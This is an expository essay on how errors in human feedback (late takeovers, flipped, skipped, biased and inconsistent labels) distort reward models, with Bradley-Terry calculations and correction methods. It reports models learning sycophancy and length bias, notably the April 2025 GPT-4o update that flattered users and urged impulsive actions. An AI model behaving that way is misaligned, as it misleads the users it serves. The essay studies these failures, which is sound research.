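The agents learned from equal amounts of data, so the late takeovers themselves lowered the score by about 20% and tripled the number of early endings. These figures can't be used to estimate the effect of late praise, because late takeovers do harm for a different reason. A supervisor who grabs the wheel just before a car hits a tree shows the car how to avoid trees but not how to stay on the road. Zhu and colleagues also measured lateness by accumulated error instead of seconds, so it is hard to convert into reaction times.

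The next experiment used human supervisors who could take over from the car in a driving game. Some reacted too slowly, and some waited to see whether the car would recover by itself. An older method treats the moments just before a takeover as bad and all other driving as good. Cars trained with it on these data crashed or left the road in every highway test, after about 130 units of distance. The seconds before a late takeover contained both good and bad driving, and some dangerous driving had brought no takeover.

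In Zhu and colleagues' method, supervisors rate how late they took over, on a four-point scale from a minor mistake to a crash that has already happened. The method then learns which stretches of driving were worse by comparing those that led to a takeover with those that did not. Cars trained this way covered about 928 units and crashed or left the road in 34% of tests. Cars trained simply to imitate the takeovers covered 510 units and crashed or left the road in 85% of tests. When the researchers replaced the supervisors' ratings with rough guesses about lateness, the figures were 706 units and 58%, so the ratings helped. The benefit was smaller in other tasks, and at a busy intersection the method prevented some crashes without helping cars complete more turns.

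### One score for a whole answer

Raters of language models judge stored text. Each judgment goes into the data with the answers it refers to, so whether the rater took three seconds or three minutes doesn't affect what the model learns. Like the teacher's "Look!", the stored answer shows what the feedback is about. The rater also has time to check a fact before deciding.

For a language model, the credit problem is working out which parts of an answer earned its score. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an answer may contain hundreds. In the simplest form of training, the program subtracts the average score from the answer's score and uses the difference to make every token in the answer more or less likely. This is the same as an eligibility trace with a λ of 1 and a single reward at the end. If a 300-token answer scores badly because of one false sentence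 of 20 tokens, training also discourages the other 280.

Many answers to the same question can reveal which part was at fault. Suppose an answer has n parts, each equally likely to be good or bad, and each adding or subtracting one point. To find out whether a given part helps, one can compare the average score of answers where it is good with the average where it is bad. The true difference is 2 points, and the standard error from N answers is 2√((n − 1)/N). Making the difference twice the standard error takes

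N = 4(n − 1)

answers. That is 36 answers for 10 parts and 396 for an agent that takes 100 steps, even if raters never make mistakes. A rater who scored each part separately would reveal the same thing with one answer, but would have to make 10 or 100 judgments about it.

The calculation also assumes that the parts vary independently. If a model opens every good answer with a compliment and no bad answer with one, no number of whole-answer scores will show how much of the score is due to the compliment and how much to the content. The same problem arises with the left turn that always follows a jump.

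Developers can divide the score more finely without asking raters for more feedback. One way is to train a second model to predict the final score from a partial answer, and give each token credit for the change in the prediction. Poole and Lee call the general form of this quantity the temporal difference error. If the predicted score is 0.6 after "The capital of Australia is" and 0.2 after "Sydney", then "Sydney" gets −0.4. The credits add up to the difference between the final score and the first prediction. But the second model learns from the same whole-answer scores, so it can just as easily give the compliment credit for a score it didn't cause.

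Another way is to fix the division in advance. *PsyEvo* (2026) describes a counseling agent that scores its own sessions and passes the final score back to earlier turns, reduced by a constant factor per turn. With a factor of 0.9, the first turn of a 20-turn session would get about 12% of the final score and the last turn 90%, so an early remark that builds trust gets some credit for later progress. Unlike TAMER's distribution, this division isn't based on any measurement of where the credit belongs, and the first turn gets the least credit even though it may have mattered most. According to the paper, only a controlled test could show whether passing the score back helps.

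An agent's environment can also provide feedback at each step. The method in *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) gives agents in a text-based household simulation −1 when the response to an action is "Nothing happens" and +1 when it begins with words such as "You open" or "You pick up". These scores are immediate and require no human time. They also reward an agent for opening the wrong drawer, a commission error built into the method. The method uses the scores only as a supplement, which should limit the harm.

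### Labels from an older model

A stored judgment can also go out of date. Suppose raters compare answers that a model wrote in January, and in June developers use the comparisons to train a successor that writes quite differently. The judgments may still be correct, since the better January answer is still the better one, but they provide little information about the choices the new model makes. Unlike a late reward, which strengthens the wrong act, an outdated label may strengthen the right one, but in a learner that no longer does either of the things the rater compared.

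The harm comes when a reward model has to judge outputs unlike any that people compared. If the January answers were all too short, raters will have preferred the longer one in most pairs, and the reward model may learn that longer is better. It could then keep rewarding length after the new model's answers have become too long. Direct preference optimization has a related problem. It adjusts how likely the model is to write the stored answers, but the new model may rarely write anything like them.

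In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested the effect of outdated feedback by collecting all comparisons of the agent's behavior at the start of training instead of throughout. A program that knew the true score made the comparisons, which ruled out human error. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it played endless rallies. Its early play had apparently given the reward model too little evidence of good play.

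Old feedback doesn't always fail this way. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, people rated the agent for 10 minutes, then a model of their ratings replaced them for another 10. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used the same recordings to improve this second stage. It turned the ratings into comparisons between moments at most 5 seconds apart, because a trainer's standard changes less over a few seconds than over a whole session. It also combined the reward models of many trainers. Agents trained on the combined model, with no one still rating them, did better than agents trained on a detailed reward designed by experts.

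How much the learner's behavior has changed since people judged it probably matters more than the age of the labels. An agent that practices for ten more minutes may still behave much as it did when people rated it, while a new generation of language model may behave very differently from the old one. Developers can keep the labels current by collecting new comparisons during training, but this takes time. According to Zhu and colleagues, Christiano and colleagues' method needed more than 5,500 comparisons to train each Atari agent. At 3 to 5 seconds each, that is roughly 5 to 8 hours of judging short clips, and long written answers take much longer to read than the clips take to watch.

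## Wrong labels in preference data

A judgment can also be wrong when the rater makes it. The rater may misread the question, click the wrong button, or pick the answer that sounds more confident. When there are only two answers to choose from, each of these mistakes produces a flipped label, which marks the worse answer as better.

A flipped label is worse than a teacher's misplaced praise because it both rewards the worse answer (a commission error) and withholds the reward from the better one (an omission error). A teacher who praises "pilot" has rewarded a wrong answer but can still reward "plumber" on the next trial.

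### From choices to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, to connect the scores of two answers, r(A) and r(B), with the chance p that a person prefers A. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, write it as

p = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Only the gap between the two scores matters. If d stands for r(A) − r(B), then

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) and d = ln(p / (1 − p))

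If 90% of people prefer answer A to answer B, A's score is higher by ln 9, or 2.20. If 60% do, the gap is 0.41, and at 50% it is zero. Developers don't need to know these percentages in advance, because the training program adjusts the scores for each comparison to make the rater's choice more probable. Over many comparisons, the predicted probabilities approach the shares of raters who chose each answer.

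Under this formula, people can disagree without anyone being wrong. When 60% of people prefer A, 40% of careful raters will choose B, and those labels are not flips. But a label from a careful rater who prefers B looks exactly like a flipped label from someone who prefers A.

### Random flips

Suppose every label has the same chance e of flipping. A label then favors A either because the rater preferred A and the label did not flip, or because the rater preferred B and it did. The share of labels that favor A is

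q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

The factor 1 − 2e also gave the contingency when a teacher made both kinds of error equally often. If people truly prefer A 90% of the time and 20% of labels are flipped, A wins 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 74% of comparisons. The learned gap between the two scores falls from 2.20 to 1.05, but A still scores higher.

The last column of the table shows how many comparisons it takes to detect a slight preference as reliably as with clean labels. This number grows as 1/(1 − 2e)².

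| Flip rate | A 90% preference appears as | Learned gap | A 60% preference appears as | Learned gap | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 60% | 0.41 | 1 × |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 58% | 0.32 | 1.6 × |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 56% | 0.24 | 2.8 × |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 54% | 0.16 | 6.3 × |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 52% | 0.08 | 25 × |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

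Developers can make up for randomly flipped labels by collecting more labels if the flip rate is below 50%, but the number they need rises steeply as the rate approaches 50%. At that point, the labels contain no information about which response people preferred.

Flipped labels shrink strong preferences the most. If 20% of labels are flipped, even a unanimous preference appears as 80%, so no learned score gap can exceed ln 4, or 1.39. A 99% preference should produce a gap of 4.60 but produces only 1.35, slightly more than the 1.05 for a 90% preference. A reward model trained on such labels may still score a dangerous error below a clumsy sentence, but by much less than it should. If developers add this score to others, a modest gain on another score could then outweigh the penalty for the dangerous error.

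Careless raters have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues model a careless rater as someone who answers some items by tossing a coin. A coin toss gives the wrong answer half the time, so tossing a coin for 20% of items is equivalent to a flip rate of 10%. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random, which is equivalent to a flip rate of 5%.

### Skipped items

A rater who skips a comparison produces no label, much as a teacher who misses a right answer gives no reward. If raters skip at random, the remaining labels favor each response in the same proportions as before. Developers who lose 20% of their labels this way can make up for it by collecting 25% more, but if 20% of the labels were flipped instead, they would need about 180% more. This supports the prediction that random skips slow learning without misdirecting it, and that each skip does less harm than a flip.

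Raters probably don't skip at random, though. Suppose 60 of 100 raters lean toward A and 40 lean toward B, but the B group is less sure. If a quarter of the A group and half of the B group skip the item, 45 votes for A and 20 for B remain. The measured preference for A is then 69% instead of 60%, and the learned gap doubles from 0.41 to 0.81, although nobody gave a wrong label.

Skipping hard items can also hide a class of mistakes. For example, raters may skip answers whose citations would take too long to check. If confident answers are usually right among the remaining easy items, the reward model can learn to score confidence highly. It will then also give high scores to confident answers with invented citations, which the raters never judged.

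Developers also leave out items on purpose. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, combine several raters' votes, giving more weight to reliable raters, and remove the pairs that appear to be ties. This is reasonable because their training method needs a winner, but it discards information. A tie between a long answer and a short one is evidence that length doesn't matter, so removing such ties leaves less evidence in the training data against rewarding length.

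### Errors that follow a feature

In Hirst's shape-naming task, every wrong name had the same chance of earning "Correct", so no wrong name had an advantage. Systematic errors, by contrast, reward one kind of wrong answer more than others, and a learner can discover which kind. For example, a teacher might praise "pilot" whenever the child says it loudly.

Suppose 70% of raters would prefer the shorter of two answers if they read both carefully. Some are in a hurry and assume the longer answer is more thorough, so 40% of those who would have preferred the shorter answer choose the longer one, and nobody switches the other way. This flips 28% of all labels. The shorter answer then wins only 42% of comparisons, so the reward model scores the longer one higher. If the same share of labels had flipped at random, the shorter answer would still have won 59%.

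Collecting more labels makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the wrong conclusion. The shorter answer's share would be 42%, give or take about 5 points with 100 labels and half a point with 10,000.

Small biases matter too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers a bias that shifts a preference from 50% to 53%, which adds only 0.12 to the score gap. That would rarely decide between two existing answers of different quality. But a language model in training writes new answers, and training favors whatever raises their scores. If a phrase adds 0.12 to any answer's score, the model can learn to use it everywhere.

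The best-documented feature is length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that always choosing the longer answer would match about 57% of human labels in two public datasets, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. It also cites evidence that training on human feedback greatly amplifies a slight preference for length in the data. Longer answers may sometimes be better, so the 57% isn't an error rate. Some attempts to remove the preference for length also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled failures on prompts where people wanted a long answer.

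*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines five such features: length, list-like structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them too much. The paper traces biases toward these features to the training data of widely used reward models. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that correcting for length alone can redirect training toward sycophancy or expressed confidence, so the biases may be connected.

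*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes the last of these mathematically. To rule out chance errors, the analysis assumes unlimited data and a reward model that fits them perfectly. Even then, if raters tend to prefer answers that agree with a user's mistake over answers that correct it, the reward model tends to score the agreeing answers higher.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

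OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. This GPT‑4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early view was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company wrote that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers and that this probably amplified the shift. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

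A user who gives flattery a thumbs-up may have liked the answer and reported that accurately, so the label isn't flipped in the usual sense. It is wrong only as a measure of what OpenAI wanted, which was an answer that served the user well. More ratings from the same users would have repeated the error.

The tests before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but measuring whether users like a model can't show whether it is sycophantic. Its automated evaluations also looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

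The case is good evidence that such a failure can reach users, but weaker evidence about the cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI's account doesn't include a test that removed only the thumbs signal.

### Adding flips on purpose

Computer scientists, like behavior analysts, have deliberately introduced errors to measure their effects. In 2021, Lee and colleagues published B-Pref, a benchmark with simulated teachers that made mistakes or skipped questions at set rates. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler that a 10% increase in flipped preference labels can lower a language model's win rate by 30%. The win rate is how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a comparison model.

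More recent experiments suggest that reward models tolerate randomly flipped labels fairly well, at least by the usual measure. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) used HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset with 160,800 training comparisons between chatbot answers. Wu randomly flipped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels and trained two reward models on the results, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion.

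With 10% of the labels swapped, accuracy on the test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The smaller model was still right on more than 61% of pairs with 30% swapped, and fell to chance only at 50%. The average score gap shrank much sooner, halving at about 16% swapped in the smaller model and 33% in the larger one.

This is roughly what the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, since random flips shrink the gap between scores long before they reverse the order. A 90% preference should lose half its gap at 19% flips, and a very slight preference at 25%. The larger model's gap shrank more slowly than the formula predicts, perhaps because one pass through the data did not fit the probabilities exactly. Accuracy is therefore a poor warning sign, because it barely changes while the gap shrinks substantially.

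Wu then used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and a reward model trained on unaltered labels judged the results. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less the chosen answers improved on random ones, and at 50% they did not improve at all. Yet every reward model, including the one trained on 50% swaps, gave its chosen answers higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen steady progress. The judge had also learned from human labels that contained errors, so the experiment measures only the harm from the added swaps.

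Random flips also made the smaller model depend more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with no flips to 0.29 with 30% of labels flipped. Perhaps length is so easy to detect that a model can still learn it when flips have obscured subtler qualities. If so, random errors in the labels can cause systematic errors in the model's scores.

The damage also depended on which labels Wu swapped. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the models learned almost nothing. Swapping the 30% with the largest gaps did much less damage. This is surprising, because mislabeling a pair with a large gap is a bigger mistake. Wu suggests that reward models learn most from pairs with small gaps. Real raters probably make most of their mistakes on these pairs, so experiments with random swaps may understate the harm.

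Other studies also find that reward models tolerate moderate random noise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some labels with random ones and tested the reward models on RewardBench, a public set of comparisons. Half of the random labels are right by chance, so the flip rate is half the share of random labels.

| Random labels | Equivalent flip rate | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
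| 0% | 0% | 84% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 80% |
| 50% | 25% | 76% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 72% |
| 100% | 50% | 53% |

Accuracy fell by only 12 points at a flip rate of 37.5%, then by another 19 as the labels lost their remaining information. Accuracy on safety comparisons fell little until then, while accuracy on difficult chat comparisons fell more. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a similar tolerance with 300,000 simulated labels, of which 33.6% differed from their noiseless versions. The trend found with clean labels persisted, though it was slightly less regular. The simulated labels came from the Bradley-Terry formula, so their noise represents honest disagreement rather than flipped labels.

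### How many labels are wrong?

Whether this tolerance is enough depends on how many labels are wrong in real datasets, and estimates vary widely. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used the program Cleanlab, which flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions. *RLTHF* (2025) describes training a reward model on all the human labels and then counting the labels that differed from the model's predictions. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compares people's judgments of a simulated robot hand with the known reward for the task.

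| Dataset | Labels counted as wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 1.4% | Pan and colleagues |
| HelpSteer | 3.6% | Pan and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback (labels from an AI model) | 6.1% | Pan and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF | 39% | Pan and colleagues |
| SHP | 48% | Pan and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF | 25% | *RLTHF* |
| TL;DR (summaries) | 20% | *RLTHF* |
| Robot hand, two datasets | 55% and 60% | *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* |

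HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF include ratings of individual answers, while HH-RLHF and SHP consist of comparisons. Pan and colleagues list 321,600 samples for HH-RLHF, exactly twice its 160,800 training pairs, so they seem to have judged each answer separately. That makes many correct labels look wrong, because an answer can be good and still lose to a better one. Their results therefore don't show that HelpSteer's raters were ten times as careful as HH-RLHF's.

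In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), an AI model judged 87% of the rejected answers in a set of HH-RLHF pairs to be safe. It judged 82% of the preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF to be unsafe, because raters had marked the safer of two answers, which could still be harmful. A program given only one answer can't determine whether the other was better or worse.

The low estimates may be misleading too, because Cleanlab looks for labels that break a pattern and can miss systematic errors. If raters almost always favored long answers, it would treat that preference as correct and flag the few labels that favored a short one. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that went unnoticed for months. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. Pan and colleagues may have used a corrected version, but a 6% estimate alone would not rule out such a bug.

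The 25% estimate for HH-RLHF doesn't separate mistakes from differences in preference. If 75% of people prefer one answer in each pair, a perfect reward model will disagree with 25% of the labels even when nobody made a mistake. Reversing the disputed labels improved the language model trained on them, so some were probably wrong, but the reversal may also have helped by making the labels more consistent.

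Disagreement between people can also come from either errors or different preferences. Wu cites 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the HH-RLHF raters. If every pair has a right answer and each person errs independently at rate e, agreement is (1 − e)² + e², so 63% implies an error rate of about 25%. But agreement would also be about 63% if nobody erred and about 75% of people preferred the same answer in each pair. Raters' agreement with their own earlier judgments is better evidence of errors, because it removes differences between people.

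The robot-hand figures come from the only datasets in the table with a known answer key. People watching the robot probably judged something other than what the reward measured. That is more likely than the literal reading of the figures, which is that reversing every label would make the data more accurate.

Even a perfect reward model couldn't identify every flipped label. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, proved that if a label is as likely to have flipped as not, the best possible guess about whether it did is wrong with probability 1/(1 + exp(|d|)), where d is the gap between the two responses' scores. If careful raters prefer one response 90% of the time, that guess is wrong one time in ten. Finding all the flips in a dataset of n pairs with one label each requires score gaps of about ln n or larger. For HH-RLHF, ln n is about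 12, and with a gap that large only about one careful rater in 160,000 would prefer the lower-scored response.

A more direct method, suggested in *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), is to have experts or a stronger AI model relabel a random 5% of the data as a check. This check is only as reliable as whoever does the relabeling. When Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) used AI judges to audit two datasets in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, judges from three companies did not always agree on which labels were wrong.

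Their audit of HelpSteer2, a later version of HelpSteer, also found a pattern in the errors that an overall noise rate would not reveal. The judge confirmed errors such as invented citations and wrong dates in some answers with a perfect helpfulness rating. Song and colleagues suggest that raters favor fluent, well-formatted answers even when they are false.

### Correcting for flips

If developers know the flip rate, they can allow for it in training. The ordinary loss for one comparison is −log p̂, where p̂ is the predicted chance that a person prefers the answer marked as better. But the label may have flipped, so the program should predict the label instead of the preference:

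loss = −log[(1 − e)p̂ + e(1 − p̂)]

With enough data, training brings the expression in square brackets to the observed share q. Solving for p̂ gives

p̂ = (q − e) / (1 − 2e)

In the earlier example, q is 74% and e is 20%, so p̂ is 0.54/0.6, or 90%. The correction restores the true preference and the full gap of 2.20.

It does this mainly by giving less weight to labels that contradict a confident prediction. Suppose the model gives the preference recorded by a label only a 10% chance. At a flip rate of 20%, that label has a 69% chance of being a flip. The corrected loss then adjusts the model only 23% as strongly as the ordinary loss would, according to a formula that Xu and colleagues derive. When a label agrees with a 90% prediction, the adjustment is 73% as strong.

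Another version takes the ordinary loss for the recorded label, subtracts part of the loss for the opposite label, and rescales the result:

[(1 − e) × loss(label) − e × loss(opposite label)] / (1 − 2e)

This equals the loss on clean labels when averaged over random flips. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) extends noise correction to unequal flip rates, as when raters favor the answer on the left. Developers can make the rates equal by swapping the order of the answers.

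Both versions need a good estimate of the flip rate, e. If developers assume 20% flips when the true rate is 10%, a 90% preference appears as 82%, and the correction gives (0.82 − 0.2)/0.6, or 103%. No probability can exceed 100%, so training keeps widening the gap without limit. Assuming too low a rate is safer, since it only leaves the gap too small. When e is close to 50%, the correction magnifies chance variation in the labels because the divisor 1 − 2e is very small. Above 50%, the labels alone can't show which way to correct. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) notes that the flip rate can be identified only if it is below 50%, because 30% flips look the same as 70% flips of the opposite preferences.

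The correction can also make a systematic error worse. In the example with the hurried raters, the shorter answer should have won 70% of the time but won only 42%. Correcting for the overall flip rate of 28% gives (0.42 − 0.28)/0.44, or 32%, which is further from the truth. The formula always moves a preference away from 50%, which is the wrong direction once errors have reversed the order of the two answers.

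Xu and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback by training a small language model with direct preference optimization. They flipped labels according to features of the answers, such as length, and compared ordinary training with two corrections. One correction assumed the same flip rate for every pair, and the other estimated a rate for each pair. They based these estimates on length alone in the tests with flipped labels, and on length and other features of the answers in the tests with the original labels. The table shows accuracy on clean test pairs.

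| Labels flipped | No correction | Same flip rate for every pair | Separate flip rate for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68% | 70% | 73% |
| 10% | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| 20% | 59% | 62% | 70% |
| 30% | 55% | 57% | 71% |
| 40% | 52% | 48% | 71% |

The single-rate correction helped a little when up to 30% of labels were flipped and did harm at 40%. Estimating the rate from length worked much better, but length was one of the features Xu and colleagues had used to choose which labels to flip, and developers rarely have such a good clue to which labels are wrong. The uncorrected model's win rate was nearly as high with 40% of labels flipped (64%) as with none (67%), so a large drop in accuracy doesn't always mean much worse answers.

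Some methods try to find the bad labels one by one. Luo and colleagues give each comparison its own weight. The weight falls when the model's prediction strongly contradicts the label, and it can reverse the label. Their language model's win rate did not fall as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%. Pan and colleagues leave out labels that conflict with those of similar answers. In their tests, this raised a language model's safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 0.727 to 0.745. They warn that the method may fail when errors resemble real preferences.

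That warning applies to any correction that uses only the labels. If longer answers keep winning, people may prefer long answers, or they may prefer good answers and mistake length for quality. The labels fit both explanations equally well, so deciding between them takes other evidence, such as a careful check of whether the longer answers are correct. OpenAI had some evidence of this kind before it released the GPT-4o update, because testers had said that something felt off.

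## Raters who contradict themselves and raters who drift

Suppose raters compare a short answer with a long one 1,000 times, and the short answer wins 600 times. The raters may have different tastes, with 60% of them always choosing the short answer and 40% always choosing the long one. Or all of them may think the short answer is better but click on the wrong one 40% of the time. Or everyone may have chosen the short answer for the first 600 comparisons, then come to expect more detail and chosen the long one for the last 400.

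These three cases are disagreement between raters, contradiction within a rater, and drift. A reward model gets the same labels in each case and learns the same score gap, 0.41 in favor of the short answer. With disagreement, that gap correctly describes a divided group, although a language model that always writes short answers will disappoint 40% of the group. With contradiction, the gap is much too small, because everybody prefers the short answer. With drift, the gap blends two standards into one that no rater held. A child, or an agent that people reward in real time, would meet the two standards one after the other and might have to unlearn the first.

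Asking for the same judgment again can separate the three cases. The table shows how often two judgments of this pair would match.

| Cause of the 60–40 split | Two raters, same day | One rater twice, same day | One rater, first day and last day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between raters | 52% | 100% | 100% |
| Contradiction within raters | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| Drift shared by all raters | 100% | 100% | 0% |

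The 52% is the chance that both judgments favor the short answer (0.6 × 0.6) plus the chance that both favor the long one (0.4 × 0.4). Developers who check only whether raters agree with each other can't tell the first two cases apart and would see nothing wrong in the third.

Raters can also disagree with each other for more than one reason. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of the word "helpful", which may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. Such raters may share values and still choose different answers. Each is consistent, so repeating items won't reveal the misunderstanding. Clearer instructions could settle a disagreement over a word but not one over values.

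### From self-agreement to an error rate

Self-agreement is how often a rater gives the same judgment when shown the same item again. Suppose there are two possible labels, and the rater picks the wrong one with chance e, independently each time. Self-agreement then follows the formula used earlier for agreement between two people:

A = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

Solving for the error rate gives

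e = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2

Random flips multiply the number of comparisons needed to detect a slight preference by 1/(1 − 2e)², which equals 1/(2A − 1).

| Self-agreement | Implied error rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3% | 1.1 × |
| 90% | 5% | 1.3 × |
| 84% | 9% | 1.5 × |
| 80% | 11% | 1.7 × |
| 76% | 14% | 1.9 × |
| 60% | 28% | 5 × |
| 50% | 50% | No number is enough |

Three of these rows come from *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026). Two of the researchers read 1,000 sentences from scientific papers, each containing the phrase "rather than", and marked whether the phrase annoyed them. In each of two batches, 40 early sentences reappeared later without warning. One reader gave the same label both times in 76% of cases and the other in 84%. In a separate set of sentences, both did so 80% of the time.

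An error here means a departure from the reader's own usual judgment, since there is no correct answer about what annoys someone. The 14% estimate is rough. Readers could also answer "unsure", and if a slip is equally likely to land on either of the other two labels, 76% self-agreement implies an error rate of 13%. The small sample adds more uncertainty. With about 80 repeats, the true self-agreement could plausibly be from 67% to 85%, and the error rate from 8% to 21%.

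The two readers agreed on 74% of the sentences, only slightly below the first reader's rate of self-agreement. But agreement was easy because most sentences annoyed neither reader. One reader was annoyed by 91 sentences and the other by 66, and only 19 sentences annoyed both. Each reader's judgments of what was annoying matched their own much more closely than the other reader's, so Zamaraeva and colleagues conclude that the two differed mainly in taste.

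### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that every item is equally easy to get wrong. If a rater instead tosses a coin on the hardest 48% of items and is always right on the others, half of the coin tosses match on a repeat, so self-agreement is 52% + 24% = 76%. Half of the coin tosses are also wrong, so the error rate is 24%, well above the 14% that the formula gives. For a rater who does no worse than guessing on any item, 14% is the lowest error rate that fits 76% self-agreement, and 24% is the highest. A rater who remembers the first answer may also repeat it, which can hide further errors.

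Errors that a rater repeats are harder to detect because they don't lower self-agreement. A rater who always preferred the worse answer would have 100% self-agreement. In a less extreme case, suppose a rater prefers the longer answer on the 20% of items where it is worse, and the better answer on the rest. The rater also slips at random 5% of the time on both kinds of item. Self-agreement is then 90.5%, and the formula gives an error rate of 5%. The true rate is 23%, because the rater is wrong on 95% of the items where the longer answer is worse and on 5% of the others.

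The formula also gives the wrong error rates when a rater's standard changes between the two viewings. A rater might begin with the right standard and later become so lenient that 24% of the labels change, all in the same direction. Self-agreement is again 76%, so the formula estimates a 14% error rate on each occasion, although the early labels contain no errors and 24% of the late ones are wrong. Nor can the formula show which set is wrong, because the numbers would be the same if the rater had started out too lenient and later adopted the right standard.

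Raters sometimes contradict themselves without making an error. If someone slightly prefers one answer and would choose it three times out of four, two of their choices will match only 62.5% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula correctly treats this as a weak preference.

### One greeting, three scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, people score how harmful it would be to answer a request. Ghafouri and colleagues used a program to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had judged, and called a pair inconsistent if its scores were at least 15 points apart. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

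The PRISM figure is a poor measure of contradiction. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, but the answers were identical in only 65. In the other 71, the rater may have scored the answers differently because one was better.

The figure is also hard to reconcile with others in the paper. An appendix gives a rate of 54.9% at the same similarity threshold, from 43,933 pairs. The average gap between scores, 23.7 points, fits this higher rate better. If only a fifth of the pairs differed by 15 points or more, those pairs would have to differ by about 60 points on average to bring the overall average to 23.7.

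In 44 pairs, the same person scored the same answer to the same prompt from the same chatbot twice, and the two scores differed by 15 to 90 points. The researchers sorted these contradictions by likely cause.

| Likely cause | Pairs | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rater had no real preference | 25 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
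| The rater formed a preference on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| The rater misread the answer or the task | 4 | An answer that only repeated the user's question | 47 and 1 |
| The rater had a real but unsettled view | 1 | A chatbot agreeing that no insurrection leader can be a good person | 63 and 85 |

The first category comes from political science. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that on some issues, many people who were asked the same survey question twice, months apart, answered almost at random. They seemed to answer without having an opinion. Someone asked to score a greeting out of 100 may do the same.

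The evidence for the second category comes from experiments in which people's answers depend on how they are asked. For example, people may choose one option over another and then give the rejected option a higher score. A rater may also find a neutral answer about Kanye West balanced one day and evasive the next, depending on which quality they notice.

The sorting is a matter of interpretation. The researchers put all 18 contradictions over greetings, thanks and similar exchanges in the first category, but they had reasoned beforehand that such exchanges give no basis for a preference. The scores alone don't rule out other causes. For instance, if the rater saw the greeting next to other chatbots' answers, the score may have depended on how good those answers were. The 44 pairs also can't show how often people contradict themselves, because the researchers picked them for their contradictions.

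### The same request in other words

PluriHarms contains no exact repeats. The 673 observations come from up to 100 people judging each of seven pairs of similar requests. One researcher decided that three pairs asked for the same thing in different words, and that in the other four, one request was clearly worse.

This changes the meaning of the 35.7%, because in 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases the person scored the worse request as more harmful by more than 15 points, as a careful rater should. In 31 cases the person scored the worse request as less harmful by more than 15 points. One person gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a cat, and 6 to a request for a more graphic version.

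The three equivalent pairs are a better test of contradiction. Scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases, but the rate varied by topic.

| Request, in two wordings | Average harm score, first wording | Average harm score, second wording | Raters more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
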